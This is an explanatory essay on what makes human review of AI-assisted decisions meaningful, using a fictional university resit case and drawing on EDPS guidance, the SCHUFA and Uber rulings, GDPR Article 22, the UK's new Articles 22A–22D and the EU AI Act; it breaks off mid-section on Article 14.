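# Meaningful human oversight of AI decisions: recommending, deciding and the limits of sign-off

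## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI's decision?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system produces, judge it and step in when it is wrong. Universities, employers, hospitals and public offices use AI to score, sort, summarise and draft in matters that affect people's lives, and they usually promise that a person keeps control of the result. The University of Otago's *Staff Use of AI Systems Policy and Procedures* (2026), for example, reserves final decisions for human judgement and tells staff to review an AI's output in full before they act on it. How much control a person has in practice depends on what they can see and change, and on whether they actually examine the output.

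Suppose a student misses a Tuesday exam because she is in hospital from Monday to Thursday with a kidney infection. On the Friday of the following week, eight working days after the exam, she asks the university for a new sitting, explains that she was too ill to write sooner, and attaches the hospital's discharge letter. The letter is dated Thursday and mentions a four-day stay. An AI system summarises the request in three lines, scores the strength of the evidence at 2 out of 10, and drafts an email refusing the request on the grounds that it came late and the letter does not cover the day of the exam. A member of staff opens the case, glances at the summary, the score and the draft, and clicks "approve", which sends the email.

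The case is fictional, and at Glasgow people rather than an AI carry out the review, but the rules are real. The University of Glasgow's *Extenuating Circumstances*, in force since August 2026, gives students five working days after an exam to apply. Staff also consider later requests if the student explains the delay, and a hospital stay is one of the examples in the rules. Evidence has to cover the date of the exam, which this letter does, though the reader has to count back from Thursday to see it. So the refusal is wrong. Under the university's *If You Disagree with a Decision*, the missed exam stays on record as a non-submission, and the student normally has five working days to ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

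The summary, score and draft that the AI produced about the student are all *outputs*. The draft is also a *recommendation*, because it proposes an outcome that someone else has to settle. The *decision* is the step that determines what happens to her, and the university would say that the member of staff made it when he clicked. His click was a *sign-off*, a person's formal approval of an output before it takes effect. It is harder to say whether a sign-off like this one decides anything, or whether the AI had in effect already decided. The member of staff is the *reviewer*, who can accept, change or reject the output. An *override* is any departure from what the AI proposed. He could have overridden the draft by granting the new sitting, or by holding the case and asking the student for a letter with clearer dates.

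*Contextualisation* means judging the AI's output by facts that the AI did not have or could not weigh. Suppose the student's mother emailed the office on the morning of the exam to say that her daughter was in hospital, and the AI cannot search that mailbox. A reviewer who remembers the email and reads the request in its light is contextualising. A careful check of the AI's work would expose the misread date, because the AI had the letter, but it would not turn up the email. Establishing such facts is most of the work in requests of this kind. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student complaints body for England and Wales, advises in *Good additional consideration processes* that such requests do not normally call for academic judgement, meaning the opinion of an academic expert. Staff have to work out what happened to the student and how it affected her ability to sit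 the exam.

### In the loop, on the loop and system-level oversight

The university could truthfully tell this student that there was a human in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, the debate on autonomous weapons, and machine learning, where people's corrections help to train a model. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that a decision system has no loop. An operator steering a robot receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back to it, but a refusal letter does not go back to where the information came from. They think the phrase mostly serves to make systems look good. That criticism is fair when the phrase is used on its own, but much weaker when an institution also spells out what happens if the person does nothing.

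Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a human in the loop, who must act before any output takes effect, and a human on the loop, who watches and can step in while outputs take effect by themselves. The resit reviewer's screen might look almost identical in both arrangements. But if the reviewer goes home early with a human-in-the-loop system, a wrong refusal stays unsent and the student waits. If the system instead emails all refusals at five o'clock unless someone stops them, the student receives the wrong refusal.

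A human in the loop can stop an error before it reaches anyone, but only if they notice it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this kind of review degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume of cases grows. It is also poor at revealing patterns. If the AI misreads every discharge letter in the same way, but a dozen members of staff each see only one such letter a term, each of them will take the misreading for a one-off.

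Putting the person on the loop saves labour and still allows them to intervene if someone spots the problem in time, but this relies on vigilance, which fades. A person who only looks at the logs once a week can improve later outputs but, as Baum and Laux point out, comes too late for the ones that have already taken effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers. The feedback may well improve later answers, but it comes after a student has already read a bad one.

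In system-level oversight, staff control the AI system as a whole by testing it, approving it for use, auditing it and withdrawing it if necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, which often uses data gathered over days or weeks, and from checks on legal and contractual duties. A trial on two hundred old requests would probably have exposed the discharge-letter fault before it affected any student. But system-level oversight can miss individual errors. An audit that finds the usual rate of refusals gives nobody a reason to reopen this one, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies the late discovery of individual harm as the main weakness of this kind of oversight.

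Baum and Laux also make the stronger claim that someone who has to approve every output is, in that role, part of the system and so not overseeing it, because oversight has to come from outside. They accept that one person can be both approver and overseer, though they expect the roles to conflict. Most people use "oversight" more loosely, but even then Baum and Laux's warning applies, because clicking "approve" proves only that someone was present at the approval step.

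### What the reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) as "the active involvement of at least one human operator" who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The operator must have proper training and enough authority to override the system. Oversight is "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making them fairer. The EDPS does not offer these definitions as legal interpretation, and the legal test of meaningful human involvement is separate. The resit reviewer was present and had the authority to override the refusal, but he evaluated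 nothing, so under the EDPS definition nobody oversaw the decision.

The EDPS bases its conditions for real evaluation on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law. They argue that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person oversees effectively if and only if they have epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. A person who lacks any one of these can't effectively review the resit request.

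Epistemic access means that reviewers have the relevant facts, or "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". If the screen shows the AI's summary and not the letter, the reviewer cannot count back from Thursday. He also has to know what he may do about a mistake, for example that the rules allow late requests after a hospital stay. A University of Kent staff blog post, *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, describes a very similar hypothetical screen for student support, where staff see a summary and can approve, edit or refer. It warns that a short summary can strip out important context. Otago tells staff to review the output in full, but a reviewer could do that without opening the letter. It also tells them to cross-check outputs against other sources of information, which is the instruction that matters for this student.

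Even if the reviewer can see the letter on the screen and spot the mistake, he still needs causal power, the ability to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", which only look like choices. The reviewer has a pseudo-option if "edit" lets him reword the refusal but not reverse it, or if "refer" sends the case to a queue that nobody reads. Managers can create the same situation without changing the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it.

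Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any option open to him and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues mention that people can lose it through severe lack of sleep or work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. On the sixtieth request of the afternoon, the resit reviewer may have the letter open and a working "reject" button but still overlook the date. EDPS restates this condition as "agency", the ability to override when appropriate, and elsewhere connects agency with staff who fear the consequences of contradicting the system. That fear is a real problem, but it has more to do with causal power, and the restatement leaves out the tired reviewer, who is probably more common in a university office.

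Even an alert reviewer is open to two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence. Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's own estimate towards a number one has already seen. A reviewer who has just read "2 out of 10" may find the hospital letter less convincing than if he had read it before seeing the score.

Finally, he has to want the review to serve its purpose. If his manager counts closed cases, or if he believes that most students who report illness are exaggerating, he may see the date, have the power to act on it, be alert, and still approve the refusal. EDPS illustrates this failure with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff could in theory override a wrong notice, but their targets rewarded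 the number of notices, and many passed them on without proper review.

The four conditions describe a person's capacity to oversee, whereas "effective" in the EDPS sense refers to outcomes, so a reviewer could meet all four and still miss the date. The conditions are also deliberately vague. How much knowledge is sufficient depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues leave the threshold open. Official policies are not much more exact. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that documents calling for "meaningful" human input never define it precisely, though they do require reviewers who understand the algorithm and have the competence and authority to override it. The conditions are most useful for diagnosis, because an institution that can identify the missing one knows what to fix and knows that adding another signature will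 not fix it.

### Three reasons for wanting a person

Institutions tend to want a person involved for three reasons, and they seldom say which one they have in mind. They want to reduce errors, to have someone answerable who can explain a decision and take the blame if it was wrong, and to show respect for the person judged by having another person consider her situation. Wilson and colleagues borrow a related division from Eggert, who raised problems of compliance, responsibility and dignity in writing about lethal AI weapons. Sterz and colleagues chose risk reduction as the aim of oversight but acknowledge other possible aims, such as accountability.

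Respect is the least obvious of these. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues from human dignity that most machine learning applications judge people by data about statistical groups, that a person can become a mere object of the process, and that algorithms cannot give reasons she could contest. The point about reasons is dated, since the AI in the resit case gave its reasons in clear English. But those reasons were wrong and nobody at the university had held them, which may be closer to what the objection meant. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) concludes that humans should make the final decision, or at least review it, especially where life opportunities or liberty are at stake.

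In universities, the demand is more procedural. The OIA guidance starts with compassion for a student who may be at her lowest point, then covers individual consideration, written reasons and a route of appeal. In *The Due Process Deficit*, Teleki, Choi and colleagues (2026) find that US universities have written AI policies faster than they have built ways for people to understand, contest and seek redress for decisions made about them. They call this a failure of procedural justice, meaning fairness in how a decision is made, whatever its result.

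In the workshops behind *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), how far participants thought a person had to be involved varied with the circumstances. When the example was stroke diagnosis, they often put accuracy and speed first. A few thought accuracy could also be a drawback, because a system's decisions may be harder to overturn if everyone knows it is highly accurate.

One of the three purposes can be achieved without the others. If the university improves the AI until it makes fewer mistakes than the staff used to make, but the man who approves its emails still doesn't read them, errors will fall. Yet a student whom the AI rightly refuses will have written an account of her illness that no person has read, and the man could not explain the decision to her. If a head of department instead signs a list of two hundred refusals every Friday, the students have a name to complain to,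 but the signature catches no errors. Nor does it clearly make the head responsible for them, because moral responsibility, according to Sterz and colleagues, requires knowledge, power and self-control. An adviser who telephones each student and listens properly, but has no authority to change anything, shows the students some respect but cannot correct errors.

In some cases, none of the three reasons has much weight. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Special Consideration Student User Guide* (2025), the university automatically approves short extensions for coursework without asking for documents, while a subject coordinator assesses requests for more than 72 hours. Students get the short extensions they ask for, so there are no wrong refusals to catch or explain, and a mistaken approval delays the coursework by about three days.

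## When does a recommendation amount to a decision?

When the University of Technology Sydney's system grants a short extension, the system clearly makes the decision. The refused resit is harder to classify because a member of staff clicked "approve", but only after the AI had read the letter, judged the evidence and picked the outcome.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely, so engineers can use the model to describe a system more exactly than by calling it manual or automatic.

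Most university tools are easy to place on this model. Software that collects transcripts from a records system acquires information. A plagiarism checker analyses information when it reports how much of an essay matches other texts, and so does a model that estimates which first-year students will drop out. An AI that proposes a mark selects an option, and if it also enters the mark in the student's record, it carries out that option. The resit AI did some of each, and a person only had to approve sending the email.

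A tool can also move from recommending towards deciding after a university has approved it. In *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, 2026), Biranchi Poudyal imagines a university approving a tool to prepare lecturers' feedback. An update then lets the tool propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", so a policy that promises human approval is still literally true, even though the software now suggests the grade and gives the reasons for it. Poudyal thinks the university should have to approve the tool again, which seems right.

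The model describes what the machine does, which does not determine how much the person does. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A lecturer who used to read an essay and decide on a mark may now read a suggested mark and decide whether to disagree. So even a tool that formally leaves the selection to a person can settle the outcome in at least four ways: by filtering out cases, setting a default, supplying a score, or writing the summary.

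### Cases that nobody reads

Suppose 1,000 students apply for 40 scholarships. An AI ranks them, and a committee reads the top 150 applications and chooses the winners. The university says that the committee awards the scholarships, which is true of the winners, but the AI decided which 850 applicants to refuse. It only advised on the other 150. By choosing to read 150 applications, the committee decided how many people to refuse unread, but not which people. Even if the chair signs the list of refusals without opening the files, the AI still decided who was on it.

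This arrangement also lets the committee correct only one kind of mistake. If the AI ranks a weak applicant 60th, the committee will read the application and can turn it down, but it will never read the best applicant's application if the AI ranks it 600th. The committee will still see a strong field, award all forty scholarships and have no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

An automatic filter does not decide in this sense if it only applies a rule that people have already set. If the scholarship is only for second-year students and the software removes everyone else, the people who wrote the rule decided those cases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes this view in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which treats a decision as involving some evaluation or analysis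 of personal information. The line is less clear for a formula that adds up points for grades, income and references, since people set that rule too. But the ICO does not accept that designing a system counts as taking part in its decisions, because design happens long before anyone applies.

The best evidence that institutions misjudge their own filters comes from hiring. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers used automated tools mostly early in the hiring process, for example to score CVs, written answers and interview transcripts. Most thought these tools only supported decisions, according to the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*. They told hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were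 unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates who scored near the bottom.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone and can read every candidate's answers, but looks mainly at the greens, opens some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. So within one hiring round, the manager decides about some candidates and the software decides about others. Rejected candidates, who have the most reason to want a human decision, are the least likely to have had one.

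It is unclear how common this is. The ICO says that "many" of the employers were likely relying on solely automated decisions, but it gives no count and carried out no audit or investigation. It did not study outcomes either, so the number of good candidates marked red is unknown. The employers volunteered, and those who agree to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

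### Defaults and the Polish job centres

An AI can also settle cases that a person does open, if the person can accept its proposal with one click but has to do extra work to change it. For example, a university's marking software might fill in a mark of 58 and require a lecturer who prefers 64 to write a justification and wait for a second marker. A busy lecturer with mild doubts will leave the 58.

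The three-category system in the Polish job centres worked much like this. It was a fairly simple points formula, not a modern AI, that used 24 pieces of information about each person. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, job centres spent most of their resources on the second category and in practice offered little to the third, which covered people facing serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the third category's share as 33%.

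The ministry had intended the system as an advisory tool, but job centre counsellors had to give reasons only if they refused a category. AlgorithmWatch reports early statistics in which counsellors changed just under 1% of categories. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a later figure that is still below 4%.

Automation bias may explain some of this, but AlgorithmWatch also points to staff mostly lacking the time to consider a category in detail and fearing trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it, whereas earlier research had concentrated on cognitive limits. A counsellor with no bias towards computers could therefore think a category was wrong and still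 have good reason to leave it unchanged.

Counsellors kept the formula's category in more than 96% of cases, but that doesn't mean the formula decided all of them. Counsellors entered many of the answers themselves, choosing from fixed lists during an interview, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that they sometimes used those answers to influence the result. A counsellor who wanted someone in the second category could pick an answer that made it more likely and then accept what the computer proposed. The records would show agreement, so the low rate of changes doesn't show how often counsellors had already shaped the result. Practice also varied. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that for many staff the computer was the ultimate decision maker, while others treated the category as one part of a broader assessment.

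### Scores and the SCHUFA ruling

Sometimes the AI only supplies a number, without recommending a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

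Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to say whether a credit score was already such a decision or only a step towards the lender's decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it, so that it plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

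The court's main practical reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it had reached the score. The bank might have to, but generally could not, because it does not have the information. Treating the score as a decision also means that SCHUFA may produce it only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, for example where a national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

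How far the ruling reaches depends on how people use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do. If a bank really weighed the score against salary, rent and savings, and often lent to people with poor scores, the same score might not be a decision. The case also involved three parties: the agency, the bank and the applicant. A business school that buys interview scores from a supplier and rejects nearly everyone below 60 is in much the same position as the bank. A university that calculates its own scores has the information and makes the final choice, so the argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker there, although its applicants depend on the score just as heavily.

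### Summaries

Of the four ways, the summary is the easiest to overlook, because it looks like clerical help. Suppose the university responds to the wrong resit refusal by removing the score and the draft email and keeping only the three-line summary, so the AI no longer recommends anything. The member of staff reads that the request came late and that the letter does not cover the day of the exam, thinks about it, and writes a refusal in his own words. He has used his own judgement, but the AI had already determined the facts he was judging, so the student is no better off.

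An accurate summary can also have this effect. A scholarship applicant might mention, in one paragraph of a four-page application, that she cared for her father throughout her second year. If the AI's summary lists only her grades, prizes and plans, a committee member who reads nothing else will see an unexplained dip in her second-year grades. She would then get no allowance for her family circumstances, even from a committee that is generous about them.

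### Preparatory tools under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act addresses the same problem by regulating the AI system. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which bring extra duties for those who build and use the system. In education, these include admissions, the evaluation of learning outcomes and the detection of prohibited behaviour in tests. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it only does one of four things: a narrow procedural task, an improvement to work that a person has already completed, a check for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, or a preparatory task. The Act exempts these systems on the assumption that they typically do not materially influence the outcome.

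The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) read these exemptions narrowly. Software that sorts university applications by the level of study applied for can be exempt. Software that scores or ranks the material, or labels it "useful" and "less useful", does more than a narrow procedural task. An AI that gives an official the relevant legal provisions may be doing preparatory work, but one that produces a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" is not. A provider cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring that a person be involved. Splitting the product up does not help either, because the Commission treats linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision.

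Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. An AI that ranks applicants for admission by how well they are likely to do is profiling them, so it stays high-risk however carefully admissions tutors read the files afterwards. By contrast, a recruitment tool can be exempt if it only organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

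BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?*, a briefing for businesses, lists summarising documents among the functions that may fall outside the high-risk rules. That may be fair for a summary of a policy manual. It is hard to justify for a summary of a student's evidence, because the Commission says an exempt system has no impact on the substance of the decision, and leaving out a hospital stay would affect the substance.

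The Act and the SCHUFA ruling can give different answers about the same tool. Article 6(3) depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and the provider makes that assessment before the system goes on the market. The ruling depends on what the recipients do with the output. For example, a provider might in good faith sell an exempt document sorter to an admissions office whose staff then stop opening one of the folders. Material influence is also a lower threshold than a determining role, so a high-risk system may still leave the decision to a person. The ruling interprets a law that already binds universities in the EU, whereas the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Commission gives 2 December 2027 as their start date for the listed uses. The guidelines, published as a draft in May 2026, are not binding.

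### Would the opposite output have changed the outcome?

A simpler test than either of these is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the AI had proposed the opposite. In the resit case, if the AI had produced a score of 8 out of 10 and a friendly draft granting the new sitting, the member of staff would presumably have approved that too, so the AI decided. If he would have opened the letter, counted back from Thursday and reached the same result with either draft, then he decided and the AI advised. In the scholarship case, if the AI had ranked the 600th applicant 60th, the committee would have read her application and she would have had a chance.

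Institutions almost never see the opposite output. They see how often people agree with the AI, but people may agree because the AI was right. If an AI is right in 96 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer who studies every file will accept 96 proposals, and a reviewer who studies nothing will accept all 100. Over a few dozen cases, their records could be identical. The Polish figure of under 4% is consistent with careful counsellors using a good formula. The phrase "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment is ambiguous in the same way, since a bank that investigated every applicant and found the scores accurate would also turn down nearly everyone with a low score. The CJEU could set this ambiguity aside only because it took as given that lenders relied strongly on the score.

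In Poland, there is reason to doubt that job centre staff accepted the profiling tool's proposals because they were right. Internal ministry papers show that officials tuned the formula to put about 60% of unemployed people in the second category and 20% in each of the others, partly for practical and economic reasons. They did no statistical analysis of people's needs or chances of finding work, so it is hard to say what would have made a category correct. AlgorithmWatch reports that, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres found the profiling useless in their daily work. People who think a tool is useless but still accept almost everything it proposes are probably not accepting the proposals on their merits.

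A university can get better evidence by making the swap. It could take old requests with a clear right answer, attach the correct draft to half and the opposite draft to the rest, and give them to reviewers without saying which is which. If reviewers approve most of the wrong drafts, the AI is deciding. The university should use only closed cases, because a reviewer who approves a wrong draft in a live case could wrongly refuse a real student's request.

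The cases have to be clear-cut because advice can properly tip a close decision. If two scholarship applicants are almost equal, a committee might choose whichever one the AI's comments favour. It might do the same with a colleague's comments, and nobody would say the colleague had made the award.

The swap also has to include everything the AI wrote. Suppose the university changes the draft in the resit case to an approval but leaves the summary as it was. The reviewer reads in the summary that the hospital letter does not cover the exam, rejects the draft and sends a refusal. He appears to pass the test because he has overridden the AI's draft, but he has relied on its misreading of the letter. To detect this, the university would have to give another member of staff the same request with the hospital letter but no summary.

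## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Courts and regulators look at who reviewed the output, what that person could see and change, and whether the review came before the decision took effect. In the EU, they start from Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case. No data protection law requires a university to run the experiment described earlier.

Article 22 is phrased as a right but works in practice as a ban with exceptions, as Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a commentary on three Dutch judgments. An institution may let a machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the institution relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.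 If the decision uses health data or other sensitive information, a machine may decide alone only with the person's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

The ban covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, so an institution can avoid it by involving a person in the decision. That involvement must be more than a token gesture, according to guidelines the EU's data protection authorities last revised in February 2018, so a university can't comply by paying someone to click "approve" all day. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

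The man who approved the resit refusal had the authority to reverse it, but he failed the test because he never opened the hospital letter, which held the relevant data. A trainee who studied the letter closely but had no authority to reverse the refusal would also fail. The guidelines are not binding law, although courts and regulators rely on them. The guidelines also don't settle how thorough a review has to be.

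### The Amsterdam rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in 2023, after Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the company's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

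On paper, this review is much better than the one in the resit case. The two employees also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment. The lower court accepted their decision as human intervention, and the drivers appealed.

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal found that Uber had made solely automated decisions about three of the four drivers. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports. The court had no examples or numbers of cases in which staff had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, which made it plausible enough that a person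 had really intervened.

The court did not establish what the risk team had done. Two conscientious analysts might have spent an hour on each driver's trips, but Uber would still have lost if it could not show how their work affected the decision. An interview is also imperfect evidence, since an employee can listen to a driver and then confirm whatever the software found. But it does give the driver a chance to supply facts that the software lacks.

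The main lesson for universities is that a policy telling staff to consider all the circumstances does not prove that they did. In the resit case, a log showing that the reviewer had opened the letter, with a sentence explaining how he had worked out the dates of the hospital stay, would be far better evidence than the policy.

The finding gave the drivers a right to an explanation. In its rulings that day, the court required Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the rough weight of each. It did not accept trade secrets as a reason for withholding everything. Uber failed to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

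But the court confined this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and points out that the Austrian data protection authority took a wider view in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a university that replaces a token reviewer with a real one owes the student less explanation of what the AI did, even though she may still want to know why it scored her evidence at 2 out of 10.

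A later and much larger case is less useful to anyone designing a review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low.

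The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from its French counterpart, CNIL. It therefore did not have to decide how much intervention would have been enough. But it treated temporary blocks as significant decisions because drivers could not earn money through Uber during them. The same reasoning could also apply to a university whose software locks students out of an online exam on suspicion of cheating, even if a member of staff looks at the case a week later. Uber has appealed, and it told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

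### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, says the proposal would move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, appears to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22 in an early compromise text, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

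Article 22 has not changed so far. EU governments agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White describes negotiations with the other EU institutions as the next step in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The debate is mainly about when an institution may make a decision without a person. Whichever side prevails, a university that says a person made the decision will still have to show that the person did more than click to approve it.

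### The UK since February 2026

The UK has already loosened its rules. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Institutions may now fully automate many more of their significant decisions, provided they put safeguards in place. The ICO calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

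Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", although Article 22D lets the government settle the point by regulation for particular kinds of case. For now, the ICO's draft guidance offers five factors:

- The person assesses the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
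- The person is able to influence the outcome.
- The person has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- The person has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- The person takes into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

Reviewers should apply these factors to every decision, and the institution should record how they were involved. The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks as a substitute. If a manager checks 20 of 200 refusals, the other 180 are still solely automated. It is also not enough for a person to enter the data and leave the rest to the system. The ICO also tells institutions to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers often find a profile hard to explain or challenge.

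The ICO gives an example of a review it regards as meaningful. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This is an easy case because the manager can read the clocking-in times directly. An example in which the system ranked people or judged their evidence would have been more helpful. The ICO also doesn't say whether the manager asked the employee about the lateness, although contact with the driver was decisive in Amsterdam.

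The guidance may still change. The ICO consulted on it until 29 May 2026 (ICO consultation page, 2026) and does not seem to have published a final version.

The draft also distinguishes human *involvement* from human *intervention*, which universities tend to confuse. In the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), involvement means a person's part in making the decision, and it determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply. Intervention is a safeguard after a solely automated decision, when the person affected asks for someone to look at it again. An appeals officer who reopens the resit case is intervening, but the original refusal remains solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in it.

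Human intervention is one of four safeguards in Article 22C. The institution must also tell people about the decision, let them make representations and let them contest it. The information must cover the particular case, including the factors that contributed to the outcome, so a general privacy notice is not enough. The person who intervenes needs the original facts and anything new the student sends in. For the resit student, the appeals officer should therefore see the hospital letter and could also consider her mother's email.

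A UK university can therefore have staff properly review each request, in which case Articles 22A to 22D do not apply. Or it can let the AI decide, tell students so, and offer them a real review if they ask. If staff approve the AI's drafts without properly reviewing them, the university is making solely automated decisions without realising it, so it has probably not told students this or explained how the AI reached the result.

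Many resit requests also contain health information. The ICO says that an institution may base a solely automated significant decision even partly on such data only if the student explicitly consents or the decision meets two conditions. It must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and one of the law's "substantial public interest" conditions must also apply. The ICO lists access to education and the award of grades among the effects that can make a decision significant, and a refusal that leaves a missed exam on a student's record would probably qualify. The careless click in the resit case may therefore have been unlawful, even though UK law now permits automated decisions much more widely.

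An institution normally has a month to respond to a challenge, and it can take two more if the request is complex. A student whose resit is in three weeks could therefore win her challenge and still miss the exam.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system, such as universities.

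Suppose a university in Vienna buys a high-risk system that marks essays. Under Article 14, the provider must supply it in a form that enables the university's reviewers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Human reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. If the provider tested it only on essays in German, a lecturer who teaches in English needs to know that. If the average mark falls by eight points overnight, somebody should be able to notice.

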